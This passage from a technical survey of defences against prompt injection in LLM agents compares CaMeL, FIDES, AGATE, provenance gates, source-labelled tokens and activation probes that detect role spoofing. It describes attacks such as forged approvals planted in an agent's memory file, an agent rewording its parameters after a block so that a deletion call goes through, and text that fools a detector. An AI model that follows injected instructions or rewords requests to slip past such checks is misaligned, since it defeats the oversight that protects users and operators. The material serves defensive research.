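*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that CaMeL loses comparatively little usefulness and is substantially more secure than defences such as tool filtering or marking untrusted text in the prompt. A plan written in advance suits AgentDojo's tasks better than it would suit some help-desk conversations. If a forum page shows that the customer needs a different kind of repair, the privileged model can't read the page and revise its plan, so it can only follow branches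 it wrote beforehand.

CaMeL's interpreter runs plans written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible types and its use of errors to control which code runs next make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends using a language designed for security.

*Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes the ban on tools. In its design, a second agent can still call some tools after reading untrusted data, because its label drops and code then restricts what it may do. At the help desk, such an agent could read the forum page and search the parts catalogue, but couldn't issue a refund. The main agent receives the result in a labelled container, and its own integrity label drops only if it reads the contents.

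FIDES also uses containers. Its planner can hold a tool result in a variable and pass it on without reading it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps untrusted data from lowering the label of the planner's context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports that FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely "with a modest loss in utility". The paper's formal result covers explicit flows, in which data passes directly into a tool call. Denning's implicit flows, in which data only affects whether something happens, are harder to rule out.

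Researchers disagree about how much FIDES relies on the model to enforce its policies. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) claims that the LLM enforces all of them, so an attack that confuses the model could defeat FIDES. Siddiqui and colleagues list FIDES among the systems that give deterministic guarantees even if the model is vulnerable, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also describes its policies as deterministic. Neither account is fully independent, because several people worked on both FIDES and Siddiqui and colleagues' paper, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* promotes a competing system. FIDES's design better fits the second account, in which code enforces the policies. Researchers could test this directly by making the model propose a forbidden call and checking whether the code stops it.

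#### AGATE

AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues, registers content from files, web pages and tool results in overlapping fragments of 12 characters. When the agent later sends data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with those fragments instead of trying to follow the data through the model. Ordinary code makes the comparison and checks for authorisation, so no model takes part in the decision.

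In one scenario, which closely resembles the help desk, the agent may process two refunds only if it has standing authorisation, and an attacker has written into its memory file that the user approved such refunds indefinitely. With no tools permitted in advance, AGATE refused the refund call because nobody had authorised it. If the operator had permitted the refund tool in advance, the call would have passed that check automatically, and only the comparison of content could have stopped it.

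That comparison failed in another scenario, where the agent's memory file contained a forged approval to permanently delete emails. AGATE blocked a call because it contained text from an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the deletion tool. The tool was simulated, so no mail was lost, but the case shows that the comparison can fail to link a request to its source once the agent rewords it.

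AGATE also blocked harmless work. It denied at least one request in six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios, with eight denials in all:

- Five came from legitimate reuse of text, such as copying part of one file into another.
- Two came from files that merely had the same name as a registered file.
- One correctly applied the configured rule.

These figures don't show how many tasks failed, because an agent may complete the task another way after a denial. The researchers removed four other false denials by no longer scanning descriptions that accompany a command but aren't part of it.

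It is harder to say how many attacks AGATE stops. The paper's 153 attack records describe what agents did without AGATE, so they don't measure blocking. Agents made the expected tool call in all 12 business scenarios on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record what happened, and in two of the 12 on DeepSeek Harness, where it could block. But the platforms differed in other ways, including whether an instruction carrying the scenario's content reached the agent. One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message to the right person. A fair test would run the same agent with blocking switched on and off.

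#### Provenance gates

Maloyan and Namiot track sources much more cautiously. The handler for incoming messages sets each tag from the authenticated sender, and the model can't edit it. Before any action with lasting effects, a gate collects the tags of everything that has appeared in the model's context. Let Π be the resulting set of sources and T the set that the owner trusts. For a recognised type of action with complete records, the gate allows it only if

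Π ⊆ T, or the owner has approved this exact action.

An approval contains a hash of the action, expires, and can be used only once. It must arrive through a separate device that the model can't write to. Rewording a request defeated AGATE's comparison, but it doesn't work here because the tags remain after the rewording.

The soundness theorem states that every action that passes the gate satisfies this condition. It depends on seven assumptions, including that every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints, that the application can list everything the model saw, and that nobody can forge or reuse an approval. If a plugin can write to the disk without passing a checkpoint, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an approved action is harmless, since an owner may approve a malicious one by mistake.

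Maloyan and Namiot built the gate and connected five of the ten checkpoints to stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduling code. The gate blocked the scheduled job from the health-check attack and allowed one that came only from the owner. They also gave a model the security warning that OpenClaw adds to outside text and asked it to set up the health check. The model created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials, and in seven of ten trials of a two-stage version. These small trials with one unnamed model support moving the check out of the prompt, but they don't measure the gate's performance in real use. Nobody has deployed the system, and the researchers left its effect on ordinary tasks for a later study.

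That effect could be large because the gate takes into account everything in the context. After the assistant has read one forum page, each later action with lasting effects needs approval. At the help desk, the customer isn't a trusted owner either, so staff would have to approve almost every order. Staff who see hundreds of routine approval requests may stop reading them.

AGATE can miss an influence because it checks only for copied text, while the provenance gates count any text that was present as an influence. CaMeL and FIDES partly avoid this trade-off by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but they need more components. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that tracking influence through variables or repeated runs can be too slow for agents that must respond quickly. It also concludes that cautious labels can make agents unusable unless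 safe automatic rules can relax them.

### Giving the model a label that text cannot write

A model normally receives role markers as tokens in the same stream as all other text, so imitation markers can mislead it. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) adds a separate input for the source of each token. The application labels every token 0 for the system, 1 for the assistant, 2 for the user or other trusted content, or 3 for untrusted data. An attacker can write anything on a forum page, but the application still labels every token of it 3.

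The number affects the model in two ways. The model first adds a learned pattern for that number to its internal representation of the token. The number then changes attention, the calculation that determines how much one token draws on another. For tokens i and j with source numbers rᵢ and rⱼ, the attention score becomes

aᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + B(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the ordinary score and B is a table of learned adjustments. The adjustment starts at a large negative value, −δ, when an assistant or user token looks at untrusted data. Subtracting δ multiplies the token's weight by e^−δ before the model rescales the weights. With δ = 5, for example, that factor is less than 1%.

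Zhang, Huang and Gu trained four open models this way. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 17–33% of the time without a defence and less than 1% of the time with the separate input, across four test sets. Much of the improvement came from the training examples, since attacks succeeded 0.3–8.6% of the time on a copy trained on the same attacks without the separate input. The input made a bigger difference on Mistral-7B, where the success rate on one test set was 17.8% without it and 0.03% with it. When the researchers switched off the attention adjustment in the trained models, attacks succeeded 12–98% of the time on the three test sets that differed from the training data.

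The defence also worked when the attacker knew the model's weights and used them to search for effective text. One such attack succeeded 50.7% of the time without a defence, 3.2% after training alone and 1.4% with the separate input. A second attack succeeded about 48% of the time without a defence. With the defence, its success rate was 1.6% according to the paper's table and 0.9% according to its text.

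However, the tests gave the model an unusual advantage because the labels pointed out the attack. In the training data and the test set built from the same source, the researchers gave number 3 only to the inserted attack and number 2 to the rest of the document. A real help desk knows that a page came from a forum but not which sentence is hostile, so it would have to mark the whole page as untrusted. The model would then ignore most of the page, including the explanation of the error code. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design also suppresses legitimate content.

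The usefulness test doesn't measure this loss, because its general questions didn't require the model to read untrusted documents. For three of the four models, a judge model preferred the protected version's answers to the original's 49–61% of the time, where 50% means equal quality. For the fourth, Mistral-7B, it preferred them 43% of the time.

The paper reports no separate test with forged chat template markers. The design should resist them, because an imitation marker can't change the number on the text that follows it, but a model can also learn to rely on other cues. Edelman and colleagues describe four earlier designs. Two from 2025, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Panickssery and Ackerman, add a role signal to every token. A third leaves gaps in the numbering of positions between messages, and a fourth sends each role through its own stream. All four proposals reported better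 resistance to prompt injection, but none included a test with forged markers. Using any of these designs requires changing the model, which a developer who rents one through an API can't do.

### Comparing the recorded role with the role the model infers

Edelman and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use a detector to look for signs that the model has misidentified a message's role. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, already has the role the application assigned to each message. If that role is "tool" but the model's activations resemble those for a user's message, the detector flags the text as role spoofing.

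The first method was to ask the model who had sent each part of a message. This worked until the attacker added an instruction to answer that everything came from a tool. Gemma 4 31B then attributed almost none of the forgeries to the user, and Qwen3.5-27B attributed only 25% to the user, so most of the attacks escaped detection. Asking also required a lot of extra computation.

The final detector uses a linear probe, as Ye and colleagues did, to predict from the model's activations whether each token belongs to tool output. The probe's training conversations contained no attacks, and it worked best when trained on messages made of random tokens. Random messages have no style that could reveal their role, which may have helped the probe learn how the model itself tracks roles.

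The probe almost perfectly separated clean conversations from kinds of forgery that weren't in its training data, including attacks that had fooled the questioning method. It also beat probes trained directly on examples of prompt injection, as well as the best of more than 100 versions based on Ye and colleagues' design. The comparison counted only forgeries that had worked on the model at least once in eight runs and allowed at most 1% false alarms. Even that rate can be too high for a busy service. At 1%, the help desk would get 100 false alarms a day if it processed 10,000 harmless tool results.

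The detector finds only role spoofing. If a forum page openly asks any AI assistant to send out the order history, the model may recognise the text as part of a web page and obey it anyway. The recorded and inferred roles then agree, so the detector flags nothing. It would probably also miss a forged staff name in a forum post, because the name misleads the model about the author but not about the message's role.

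The detector also works only if the recorded role is correct. If the application labels the forum page as a user message, both the recorded role and the role the model perceives are "user", and the detector misses the error. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, so in practice the provider or someone running an open model has to install it, and a company using a hosted model can't.

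### Should developers rely on systems or on better models?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that defences inside the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers. It recommends treating the model as an unreliable component and securing the system around it, as computer security has done with other components for decades. Its three main mechanisms are a provable separation of instructions from data, policies that give each task only the permissions it needs, and control of information flow. Based on its case studies, it predicts that these would eliminate a large fraction of attacks, but it doesn't test this prediction, and it lists open research problems.

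This argument holds even for the best-trained models, despite their low attack success rates, because attackers can try again. In one of the adaptive tests in *Origin Is All You Need*, the lower success rate was 1.4% per attempt. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 76% chance of at least one success. A check in code blocks a forbidden action as reliably on the hundredth attempt as on the first, as long as its labels and policy are correct.

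But code can check only what its policy describes. A customer may want the assistant to follow repair steps from the forum, so the shop can't simply forbid the page from influencing the answer. If a hostile post recommends a repair that damages the printer, the assistant may repeat it without calling any tool, and a check on refunds wouldn't catch that. A model that notices dangerous or misleading advice helps in such cases. The secure systems also rely on models for some steps. In CaMeL, a better quarantined model would extract the right part number more often, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

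Training may also remove some weaknesses entirely, possibly including the kinds of role spoofing that Edelman and colleagues studied, though they consider training a brittle solution.

The systems argument is stronger for actions that can do lasting harm, such as refunds, but a more robust model still makes staff approval safer. Suppose attackers make 500 attempts to get a refund and staff wrongly approve 2% of the fraudulent requests that reach them. If the model complies with 20% of the attempts, staff receive 100 requests and approve two on average. If it complies with 1%, they receive five and approve an average of 0.1.
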